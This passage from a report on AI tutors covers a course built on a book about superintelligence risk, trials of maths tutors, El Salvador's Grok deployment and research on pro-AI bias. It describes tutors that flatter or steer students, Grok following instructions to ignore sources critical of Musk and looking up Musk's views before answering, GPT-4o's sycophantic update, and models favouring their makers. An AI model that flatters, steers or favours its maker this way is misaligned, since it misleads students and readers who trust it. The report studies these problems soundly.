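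This is a little surprising, because Lens Academy criticises other AI safety courses for measuring whether students have read something rather than whether they can explain it. Its own tests should produce the right data. It could run half of its groups without the tutor, keep the readings and meetings the same, and compare the final answers. Twenty students would be too few, but a few larger intakes might be enough. Brinkman has warned people who start AI safety projects that a project can be failing without their knowing it.

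### One book, one thesis

The set book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. A course built on the book can be one-sided even if the model behind the tutor is neutral, because whoever designed the course chose which claims students recall, which questions they answer and what counts as a good answer.

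In *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies*, Lens Academy openly says it chose the book because it found few other introductions that were easy to follow, and because the book seems good at making newcomers worry. Its evidence is slight: one trial reading group that felt like a success, and several people who mentioned the book when they applied to another organisation's programme. Lens Academy hopes the book will convince enough readers for the world to pause the development of superintelligence.

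The same post observes that the book convinces newcomers more than AI safety specialists who don't already share its view. Lens Academy attributes this mostly to the book's style, which suits a general audience because it relies on parables and analogies rather than explaining the evidence in depth. Many specialists also already know MIRI's position as a minority view in their field. But specialists have heard the counterarguments too, which is at least as good an explanation. If that is why they are less convinced, the book's success with newcomers is a reason for a teacher to add the counterarguments.

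A course can teach well with a single book. Philosophy students may spend a term on one dialogue by Plato, and the participant who described the course thought that a single text made the discussions better. Students who follow one long argument can find its weakest step, which is hard to do with 30 short articles. But Lens Academy, like SHIC, hopes that students will act on what they learn, whereas a philosophy teacher doesn't usually need the class to agree with Plato. Its platform also includes a separate AI coach that gives advice on careers in AI safety, so students may be encouraged to join the field while they are still making up their minds.

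Other parts of the course work against this. Students have to write down which claims they doubt, and one student praised the "mixture of opinions" in the groups. Lens Academy's other courses draw on many sources, and Brinkman has said that the introductory course will probably add some too. But the additions he mentions are about the AI safety field and what students might do next. Neither would give students a critic of the book, which the course could do by assigning one good reply to it each week.

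The company that made the underlying model could also bias the tutor, and there is some evidence that models favour AI or their makers. This bias might be the opposite of the book's, since the book says that nobody should build superintelligence, while the leading models come from companies that are trying to build very advanced AI. Students can at least see the author's bias on the book's cover. The course's instructions to its tutor may strengthen or hide the model's bias, and students normally can't read them.

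### An invented exchange

Suppose a student has just read a chapter on why superintelligence would be dangerous. Earlier at school she learned, correctly, that chatbots have no feelings, and she writes to the tutor that a computer can't want anything, so it can't want to kill us. (This student and the replies below are invented. They are not from Lens Academy.)

The objection is weak, because the argument for danger doesn't depend on feelings. A tutor that corrected her might mention that a chess program takes your queen without wishing you harm, and ask whether a system could do damage in the same way. It would then help her find a better objection, such as asking why a more capable system should end up with harmful goals if developers have mostly managed to make today's chatbots behave as intended. People who study AI disagree about the answer.

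A sycophantic tutor would tell her she had noticed something many experts overlook. She would enjoy the lesson and repeat the argument to her group, where someone might point out its flaws.

Steering is harder to notice. The tutor could give the same chess example, then ask what a system much better than people at everything would do with people who got in its way. Each question would be reasonable, and the student would seem to reach the book's conclusion by herself. But the tutor would have led her from "a system without feelings could do harm" to "superintelligence would kill everyone" while skipping steps such as whether the system would have harmful goals and whether anyone could stop it. She would never hear the better objection. The transcript would look like excellent teaching, and she would get full marks under a marking scheme that rewarded the book's reply.

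One way to detect steering is to give the tutor equally bad arguments for the other side. A student might write that AI will kill us because it will hate being our slave. This agrees with the book's conclusion, but it makes the same mistake about feelings. An evaluator could write 20 weak objections and 20 weak arguments in favour, matched for quality, and calculate

slant = share of weak objections corrected − share of weak supporting arguments corrected.

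If the tutor corrected 18 of the 20 objections and 9 of the 20 supporting arguments, the slant would be 90% − 45%, or 45 percentage points towards the book. A tutor that flattered everyone would score close to zero, so the evaluator should report both percentages as well as the difference.

### Who checks the tutor

Lens Academy has a tool for trying out the tutor's instructions, and it keeps its learning goals separate from the course material so that outside experts can review them more easily. It has also asked readers with experience in AI safety to tell it what is missing or wrong. These are good practices for a very small team. But a review of the goals doesn't cover what the tutor says to a particular student, and the experts most likely to volunteer already share the organisation's concern. The navigators can follow students' progress, and during the meeting a student may mention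 something odd that the tutor said. It is not clear whether anyone regularly reads the tutor's conversations.

Experience with other home-made chatbots suggests that builders' own checks miss a lot. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 214 chatbots. Several of the researchers were from the team behind the prompting module. The chatbots were built by 87 people who work in higher education and were taking an online AI course from Carnegie Mellon. They wrote each chatbot's instructions in ordinary language on Playlab, a nonprofit platform that records every conversation. The records ran from February 2025 to July 2026 and contained 17,407 messages. Thirty-six of the chatbots reached the students or staff they were meant for.

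Builders were better at specifying what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Excluding 27 chatbots that still had the unedited template instructions, every builder named at least one task, but only a third told the chatbot to hold back direct answers and about one in ten mentioned hallucination. Builders did little testing. They repeatedly tested and revised 14% of the chatbots, ran a few deliberate checks on 29%, played casually with 39% and hardly tried the other 19%. In most cases they did all their testing in a single day.

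The builders mainly tested their chatbots the way a cooperative student would use them. For each chatbot in use, Xiao and colleagues listed the kinds of request users made and checked whether the builder's own conversations included them. Builders had tried 91% of the ordinary kinds. Counting each chatbot separately, users also tried 23 kinds of misuse, such as getting the chatbot to write an essay for them or give up an answer. Builders had tried six of these (26%).

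Handing over answers made up 38% of the failures that users met, compared with 4% of those that builders saw. 92% of these failures came from chatbots whose instructions already forbade it, but the builders mostly hadn't tried to make the chatbots break that rule. Overall, 75% of replies to users were consistent with the chatbot's instructions, though this doesn't measure accuracy, since a chatbot can follow its instructions and still get a date wrong.

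Chatbots whose builders had tested them more did not fail less often. With only 36 chatbots in use, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but more test conversations of the same friendly kind probably would not help much. The counts are also approximate because an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the messages. Its agreement with a human checker was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the users were adults, and teenagers might well be more inventive.

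Xiao and colleagues recommend that builders run at least one test conversation for each kind of misuse that earlier users have attempted. A tutor that teaches about AI risk needs more tests, because its users can run into trouble without misusing it. A tester could pose as a student who agrees with everything, one who asks which company made the model and whether to trust it, or a 14-year-old who has read the book and can't sleep. Someone who disagrees with the book should mark the replies.

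## Trials of AI tutors: accuracy and effects on learning

The most detailed count of an AI tutor's factual errors comes from a trial in school mathematics. Google and Eedi, a London company that runs a maths practice website, tested a tutor called LearnLM and reported the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

### How often LearnLM was wrong

LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini with extra training for teaching. Over seven weeks in May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools used Eedi's website in their maths lessons. A student who gets the first question on a topic wrong on the site receives help and then tries again. Google and Eedi randomly assigned 91 students to get a pre-written hint matched to their mistake and 74 to get a text chat with a tutor. They also randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working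 alone or a human tutor supervising LearnLM. The 17 tutors, all experienced teachers, read every message LearnLM drafted and could send, edit or replace it. Students saw the same screen in both kinds of chat.

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% when counting drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or swap an emoji. Tutors most often edited drafts because of their pace (44% of edits). LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had understood, and the student lost patience. About a fifth of the edits adjusted the tone.

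Google and Eedi found no harmful drafts and five factual errors among 3,617 drafts, or 0.14% (the paper rounds this to 0.1%). The tutors found these errors by rechecking the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, but they did not recheck the 2,691 they had sent unchanged. An experienced maths teacher probably misses few errors but could miss some while supervising several chats at once, so five is a minimum.

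Suppose the true rate is one error per 1,000 messages. If each of the 30 students in a class receives 40 messages, the expected number of errors is

30 × 40 × 1/1,000 = 1.2,

so the class meets about one. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. With the unrounded rate, the class would expect 1.7 errors. Most teachers could live with that in maths, where a wrong step often produces an answer that obviously doesn't fit.

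### The 5.5-point gain and the larger trial

Students who chatted with a tutor of either kind did much better straight afterwards than students who only saw a hint.

| Result after the help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

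The last row is the most informative, because students answered that question without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the researchers' 95% range for the true difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so there may be no real lead. The result also compares a human with an AI assistant to a human alone, so it provides little evidence of what LearnLM would have achieved by itself.

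Google, which makes the model, and Eedi, which runs the platform, both had an interest in the result. The ethics committee that reviewed the trial belongs to Google DeepMind. The paper acknowledges that the trial measured learning only on Eedi's own questions, and that it could not show the effects of months with either kind of tutor because the same student could have a human tutor one day and LearnLM the next.

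Eedi and Google DeepMind then ran a trial that addressed both problems, and its results were less favourable. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) describes the trial, which lasted ten weeks and involved 1,179 students at ten UK schools. Each student kept the same kind of help throughout. After a chat with a human or an AI tutor, students got 56% to 58% of similar questions right, compared with 43% after standard help from the app, and the AI tutor no longer outperformed the human tutors. On Star Maths, a broad standardised test that 916 students took before and after the trial, neither kind of tutoring brought any gain over standard help. Girls seemed to benefit slightly, while boys may have done worse.

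The flat test result Eedi published means that success on the next question is a poor guide to what students will know at the end of term. The chats may still have been useful, since tutored students covered fewer topics in more depth, and half an hour a week is not much time.

Other comparisons of AI and human tutors disagree. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equal gains on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one tool struggled to give good feedback. It adds that the UK government plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged students even though researchers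 consider the evidence lacking.

### Why the error rate may not carry over

A tutor that talks to teenagers about AI risk would probably not match LearnLM's rate of one error per 1,000 messages, partly because LearnLM had so much help. Eedi's system gave it the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind that answer. Google and Eedi say the result is limited evidence for subjects such as history and literature, which depend more on interpretation. Eedi's students chose from four options, but if a student asks how many AI researchers expect a catastrophe, the answer depends on which survey the tutor uses, how that survey worded the question and who replied.

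Supervision also affected later messages, because LearnLM's next draft started from the version the tutor had corrected. Without a supervisor, an early mistake stays in the conversation and the model may build on it. Students would also receive the quarter of messages that the tutors thought needed changing. Eedi's chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, told The 74 that having experts check every message is too expensive to scale up. In September the company began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI tutor talks to them directly and humans step in only if a conversation goes wrong. The trial's error rate will be more useful to schools than the 2025 figure, though it will still cover only maths.

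Errors are also harder to define in a conversation about AI risk than in a maths lesson, where two teachers will agree that an equation is wrong. Two people reviewing a conversation about superintelligence may disagree about whether "most experts are worried" is true, misleading or a fair summary. A count of factual errors would also miss most flattery and any slanted account that contains no false statements.

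Facts about AI are often recent or obscure, so a tutor may not know them, and it may guess instead of admitting this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported guessing rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

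Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which makes it easy to misread. It does not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. The calculation is

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ questions the model did not answer correctly,

so questions that the model got right don't count at all. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. With a guessing rate of 59%, it would give about 18 false answers to the other 30 and decline to answer 12. With a rate of 4%, it would give about one false answer and decline 29. A model that knows more can also guess more often and still mislead students less. If it got 95 questions right and guessed at 59% of the rest, it would give three false answers, while a model that got 60 right and guessed at 11% of the rest would give four.

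This figure seems more relevant than LearnLM's error rate for a tutor that has to discuss recent events, since nobody gives the model the answer. A teacher can do a rough version of the test in ten minutes by asking a tutor to summarise five made-up AI safety reports and counting how many it describes.

### An early warning from Turkey

Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues showed that an accurate tutor may still do students no good, in a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, published in 2025. Some students practised maths with a chatbot much like the standard ChatGPT of the time, others used a version that guided them towards a solution without giving it away, and a third group had no AI. The trial had four 90-minute sessions, according to Live in the Future, a website that summarised it.

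The plain chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48% and the guided version by 127%. The researchers then set an exam without either chatbot. Students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, presumably because they had let it do the work. Students who had used the guided version did about as well as those without AI, despite their large gains in practice. The trial shows only that guidance prevented the harm, although people often cite it as proof that a well-designed tutor works.

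The chatbots in the trial ran on GPT-4, an old model, but a better model can do even more of a student's homework. PPC Land reports on a 2026 working paper that followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months. Homework scores rose by 18% with generative AI use, while scores in closed-book exams fell by 20%. The study was not randomised, so other differences between students who used AI and those who didn't may explain part of these results.

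### Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland

Three newer and larger trials tested AI tutors in ordinary courses. One found a clear gain, one found a small gain that the tutor may not have caused, and one found a loss.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in grades 7 and 8 | About 2,500, in grades 6 to 8 and behind in maths | 2,379 undergraduates |
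| What chance assigned | 48 classrooms | 53 year groups in 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Outcome | Maths test by an outside firm | Standard maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |
| A middle student moves to | 60th percentile | 52nd or 53rd percentile | 36th percentile |
| Who ran or paid for it | Google and Fab AI | Independent researchers, with foundation and public money | The university that built the tutor |

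If scores follow a bell curve, the Sierra Leonean result would move a middle-ranked student ahead of another 10% of her peers, while the Maryland result would move her behind about another 14%.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone by Google and its partner Fab AI. They tested Guided Learning, a setting in which Gemini asks questions and gives hints. Half of the classrooms in each year group at 12 schools used it for two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked through it with Gemini in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Google asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks, and classes used it for about 15. Oxford MeasurEd, a separate firm, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini, which is a useful safeguard when a company tests its own product.

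The estimated gain is 0.26 standard deviations, but the range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. A gain in that range would move an average student to somewhere between the 51st and 69th percentiles. Google's report equates the 0.26 gain to more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, which partly reflects how slow that progress is. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, the main analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 students, and data collection ended on 10 December 2025, five days after the last lessons. Nobody therefore knows whether the gain lasted. Students who were already good at maths gained more. The report estimates that a student one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45 standard deviations, and one equally far below it about 0.06.

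The Tennessee trial was longer and more independent. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the nonprofit learning site Khan Academy, in daily maths sessions for students who had fallen behind. In each school, one or two of the three year groups were randomly chosen to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other year groups had their usual extra lessons, which in most schools included some maths software without a chatbot. The students with Khanmigo gained slightly more, but the difference was about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy's exercises alone. The trial had no group that used the exercises without the tutor, so it can't show how much Khanmigo added.

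Khan Academy did not design, run or fund the study. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Sal Khan, focuses on a favourable figure from the paper, an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That figure is fair for students who keep attending, but it doesn't show what a school should expect on average, since some students leave the sessions. It also measures the effect of the whole programme, not the chatbot alone.

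A university in Maryland tested its own study assistant, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used materials selected by each instructor. The provost wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students, so 15 of 30 instructors were randomly assigned to have it in their classes, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in classes with the assistant than in classes of the same course without it. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29, with weaker evidence. Students in classes with the assistant also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

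The provost is one of the paper's authors, so the university published a result that counts against its own product. That makes deliberate slant unlikely, but the result has another problem. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out that only about 15% of the students who could use the assistant ever did, and that about 40% of those users had a single session. If the whole effect across all courses came from the students who used it, the effect on each would have to be

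−0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −1.9 standard deviations.

That would drop a middle student to about the 3rd percentile, in many cases after one chat, which isn't believable. The assistant might have affected students who never opened it, for example if its presence on the course page encouraged them to use ChatGPT, or if instructors taught differently because they had it. The two groups of instructors may also have differed. With 15 instructors in each group, and course grades as the outcome rather than a common exam, a few strict markers could make a large difference. The trial is a good reason not to assume that such a tool will help, but it is weak evidence that talking to it does harm.

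### What could account for the differences

Students in the three trials spent very different amounts of time with the tutor. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the full 12 hours, because the teacher made Gemini part of the lesson. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions with a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that most students didn't use it that way.

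Making an AI tutor easier to reach doesn't seem to be enough to get students to use it more. In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically soon after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. Stanford University researchers had human tutors encourage children to use an AI reading tutor, but this added only one to four minutes of use a week, according to the SCALE Initiative's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*.

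Goblins, a maths site that Barshay describes, is a more promising case. Teachers choose the problems, and students can talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half of the 6,000 students who had access solved at least two problems a week. These students scored higher in maths than similar students who used the site less, though they may simply have been more motivated.

However, low use can't be the whole explanation. In Eedi's larger trial, a chat started whenever a tutored student got a question wrong, so those students could hardly avoid the tutor, but their Star Maths scores still didn't improve.

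The teachers' role also differed. Google's report says that the Sierra Leonean teachers were essential to the result because they planned the lessons, set the opening questions and led the discussion. The Maryland instructors received a finished tool and some guidance. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also suggests that the teacher's role matters. It covers 7,200 students whose instructors designed their own uses of AI, and reports that this improved learning but not engagement or satisfaction. But the trial in Sierra Leone changed several things at once. The Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a fixed lesson structure. All the teachers had the same training, but the other classes had ordinary lessons. A third group with the same devices and lesson structure, but ordinary exercises on the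 screen, would have shown how much of the effect came from Gemini.

What the tutor replaced may matter just as much. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so even a mediocre AI tutor could help a lot. The Tennessee students who didn't get Khanmigo were already in small groups with a teacher, often with practice software.

AI tutors also differ in whether they give hints or answers, a distinction the Turkish trial made well known. In Sierra Leone, only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. The Maryland assistant answered questions directly unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors ended the semester with that mode on. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while fewer than 1% asked for feedback on their own work. These findings fit the idea that students learn more from hints and that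 giving them answers harms learning. But Khanmigo also withholds answers, and its students mostly ignored it.

Studies of adults also have mixed results. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) compared university students who got an AI tutor only after reading a text by themselves with students who had unlimited access from the start. The students with unlimited access did better by 0.21 standard deviations. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of randomised trials, includes one trial in which the effect was 0.86 standard deviations with guidance on how to use the AI and 0.09 without it, and another in which neither guided nor unlimited access had a clear effect. Refusing to give answers probably protects students who would otherwise copy them, but it can hinder students who are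 trying to understand something, as the tutors who had to cut short LearnLM's questions found.

Sponsorship doesn't clearly predict the results. A company ran the trial with the largest gain of the three, but Google DeepMind and Eedi also reported a flat result, and Maryland reported a loss. Sponsors may have more influence over what is tested than over the results. Google tested Gemini in lessons that trained teachers had planned around it, which is a sensible way to use it and probably the most favourable. A school that buys the chatbot without the training and planning shouldn't expect the same gain. Google says it is running similar trials in several countries and registers its plans in advance, so outsiders will be able to check whether it publishes the results of every trial.

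### Testing a tutor that teaches about AI risk

These trials measured maths scores, exam results and course grades, and none tested teaching about AI risk. The finding most likely to carry over is that students seldom use a tutor when it is optional. A school that puts an "Ask me about AI safety" button on its website will probably get few serious questions. Lens Academy is more likely to get students to use its tutor, since writing for it is part of each unit. But its students chose to take the course, and a compulsory class would include many who wouldn't have.

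A trial of such a tutor could combine the best parts of these trials. It would randomly assign whole classes to one of three versions of the same unit: one with the AI tutor, one with the tutor's questions printed on paper, and one with a discussion led by the teacher. Including the printed version would separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of good questions, which the trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee could not do. A month later, without using AI, students would look for errors in a chatbot's answer on a new topic and give the best argument against their own view of catastrophic risk. People who had no part in the teaching would mark the answers without knowing which class each student came from.

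The accuracy check would also have to be stricter than the one in the LearnLM trial. Reviewers should read a large random sample of all the tutor's messages, including those that nobody had questioned. Even if they found no errors, they would have to read about 3,000 messages to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below one in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

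## Whether a company's chatbot can teach fairly about AI: Grok in El Salvador and tests of bias

An AI tutor could pass a strict accuracy check and still give students a slanted picture of AI, for example by describing every danger correctly and then calling each one unlikely. The company that made the model may benefit from this slant. This matters most where a whole country relies on one company's chatbot, as El Salvador has agreed to do in its public schools.

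### What El Salvador was promised and what it has

On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools and over one million students in El Salvador within two years. That would cover most of the country's public school students, who number more than 1.2 million from kindergarten to the end of high school, according to NDTV's *El Salvador To Deploy Musk's Grok In Over 5,000 Public Schools* (2025). The tutor, which xAI and the government would develop together, is meant to follow the curriculum and adjust to each student's pace, preferences and level. President Nayib Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation". Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) reports that a government official has since called it "the World's AI Sandbox" and contrasted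 it with countries that build regulatory walls.

xAI's announcement mentions safety and responsible use, but not lessons on the risks of AI or an outside check on what Grok tells students. Students will ask about AI anyway. A girl who wants to know whether AI will take her mother's job gets a lesson on AI risk from Grok, whether or not the curriculum has one.

It is hard to find out how much of the plan exists. In May 2026, *Grok in Schools and AI Doctors*, a promotional article from El Salvador in English, described a nationwide "Grok AI Tutor" for grades 1 to 9. On 30 August, Musk posted that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", and Bukele replied that great news would follow in a week, according to Martínez's *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (2026). Musk was sharing an interview in which a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in xAI,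 said the schools had received Grok free.

The news was about a pilot in 171 public schools. In June, 1,198 of their students took PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test that lets individual schools compare themselves with other countries. Bukele said their results in reading, maths and science were comparable with the German and Swedish averages of 2022. But Minero's *Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel de Alemania y Suecia* (2026) reports that the pilot had run for just over a year, so it began before the agreement with xAI. The pilot also used several products. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists Grok alongside tools from Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, and there seems to be no public record of how many students used each.

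Bukele has been fairly careful about the result. *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) quotes posts in which he said that the schools were not a representative sample and that the government had included them because they had basic infrastructure, an internet connection and a community willing to take part. He added that the AI tutors alone could not explain the results, since the schools also received teacher training and other support.

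The national results show how much there is to explain. El Salvador scored 346 in maths, 366 in reading and 385 in science in PISA 2025. (El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) prints the maths and science scores the other way round, but only this order fits the gains it reports since 2022.) Germany scored 475 in maths in 2022. The designers of PISA originally set its scale so that one standard deviation was 100 points, which makes the gap

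(475 − 346) ÷ 100 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations.

That is five times the gain in Google's Sierra Leone trial. If the pilot schools had started at the national average, they would have had to close this gap in little more than a year. It is much more likely that they started well ahead. The schools tested only seven students each on average, so how they picked those students also matters.

The wider reform began with ten schools in 2024, has reached 1,000 and aims to benefit about 500,000 students, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). This student target is half of xAI's figure. Bukele says every public school will join within 18 months, which would be about three months after xAI's two-year period ends. The World Bank (2026) is lending the country US$501 million for the reform and will release the money as schools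 show progress in learning and using technology. The government therefore has a financial reason, as well as a political one, to report success. Even a flawless maths result would not show whether Grok is fair when a student asks about AI, Musk or Bukele.

### How Grok's answers changed in 2025

Grok has an unusually well-documented history of sudden changes. Most of those below concern the version that answers users on X, Musk's social network.

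| 2025 | What Grok did | How xAI explained it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee had added the instruction without asking |
| May | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | Someone had made an unauthorised change to its instructions |
| July | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | A code update, live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions to match the tone of users' posts and not to fear causing offence |
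| July | Searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians | The model had inferred that, as xAI's product, it should look for the company's view |

Newsday's report on the El Salvador agreement recalled the Hitler posts, which xAI removed. By then, French authorities were investigating Grok over claims that denied the truth about the Auschwitz extermination camp, according to The Tico Times (2025).

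Even if all of xAI's explanations are true, one employee was able to change what a chatbot told millions of people, and nobody stopped it. For a school, this is hardly better than a deliberate policy. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, have someone review every change and monitor answers around the clock, but the Hitler posts came less than two months later.

Other changes were deliberate. In July 2025 a user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of the chatbot's published instructions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third, mostly on social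 issues, had moved to the left, so xAI could steer Grok, but not precisely.

### How a maker shapes answers

A developer first influences a chatbot through its training data, by choosing which text to include, deciding how often to repeat it, and sometimes writing new text. In June 2025 Musk said he wanted to use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correct what he considered errors, and train the next model on the result. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the effect of text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained small models on different amounts of writing about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of harmful choices the models made on a test from 45% to 9%. Tice and colleagues wanted safer models, but a company could use the same method to make a tutor describe AI as safer than it is.

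The next stage is training on people's preferences. The company writes the guidelines that the people comparing answers follow. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI's guidelines told its raters to watch for "woke ideology". Even a mild preference can have a big effect here. In a standard form of this training, if the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, the odds afterwards are

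odds after training = (odds that raters prefer the answer)^(1/β),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Say raters prefer a reassuring answer about AI to an equally accurate worrying one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. With β at 0.1, the odds after training are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model now gives the reassuring answer 98% of the time, though four in ten raters would have chosen the other. Nobody needs to have intended this.

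Such training can easily go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become far too flattering. The company said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened a signal that kept flattery in check.

Finally, the developer gives the finished model standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation and the user doesn't normally see. Changing them takes minutes and needs no retraining, which is why three of the four episodes in the table could start so suddenly. A company can also write different instructions for each customer. In El Salvador, the government is developing the tutor with xAI, so it might also influence the instructions. Human rights groups say that Bukele's campaign against gangs has put thousands of innocent people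 in prison, and a student may well ask the tutor whether that is true.

### Do chatbots favour AI?

None of this shows that models are biased about AI, and political slant in Grok is weak evidence about other models and subjects. Experiments on language models in general are more useful.

Benaya Trabelsi, Jonathan Shaki and Sarit Kraus looked for such a bias in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked models for advice on open questions, such as what to study or invest in, and counted how often the suggestions involved AI. All kinds of models suggested AI disproportionately often, and the commercial ones did so almost every time. The researchers also had models estimate salaries for AI jobs and closely matched jobs outside AI. The commercial models overestimated AI salaries by about 10 percentage points more.

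A student choosing a degree should know about this, but it may not be favouritism. In the last experiment, the researchers examined how open models represent academic fields internally. "Artificial intelligence" was the field closest to general phrases about research fields, whether positive, negative or neutral. That suggests AI is simply prominent in the models, perhaps because so much recent text is about it. Such prominence might lead a model to recommend AI as a career and also to predict that AI will end in disaster.

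Language models also seem to favour text written by models. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a language model. GPT-4 chose the model's version about nine times in ten. The 13 people who made the same comparisons chose it little more than a third of the time, so better writing is an unlikely explanation. The results for research papers and films were similar, but the gaps were smaller. If a school uses one chatbot to mark another's lessons, the marks may therefore be too high.

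The closest evidence on loyalty to a maker comes from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), by Steven Lehr, Mina Cikara and Mahzarin Banaji. In about 20,000 queries, the researchers asked four widely used models to pair positive and negative words with the names of chatbots, companies and chief executives. The models overwhelmingly gave the positive words to their own names, companies and chief executives. This preference vanished when the researchers reached the same models through the programming interface (API), apparently because the models often didn't recognise which model they were. It returned when the researchers told a model its true identity, and a model convinced that it was a competitor favoured the competitor instead. The bias also appeared when models judged job candidates and proposals for medical chatbots.

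Pairing words is very different from teaching a lesson, but the result matters for schools because a tutor's standing instructions often specify its identity. An evaluator who tests the model without those instructions could find no bias, while students using the finished tutor encounter a good deal of it.

### Flattery can push either way

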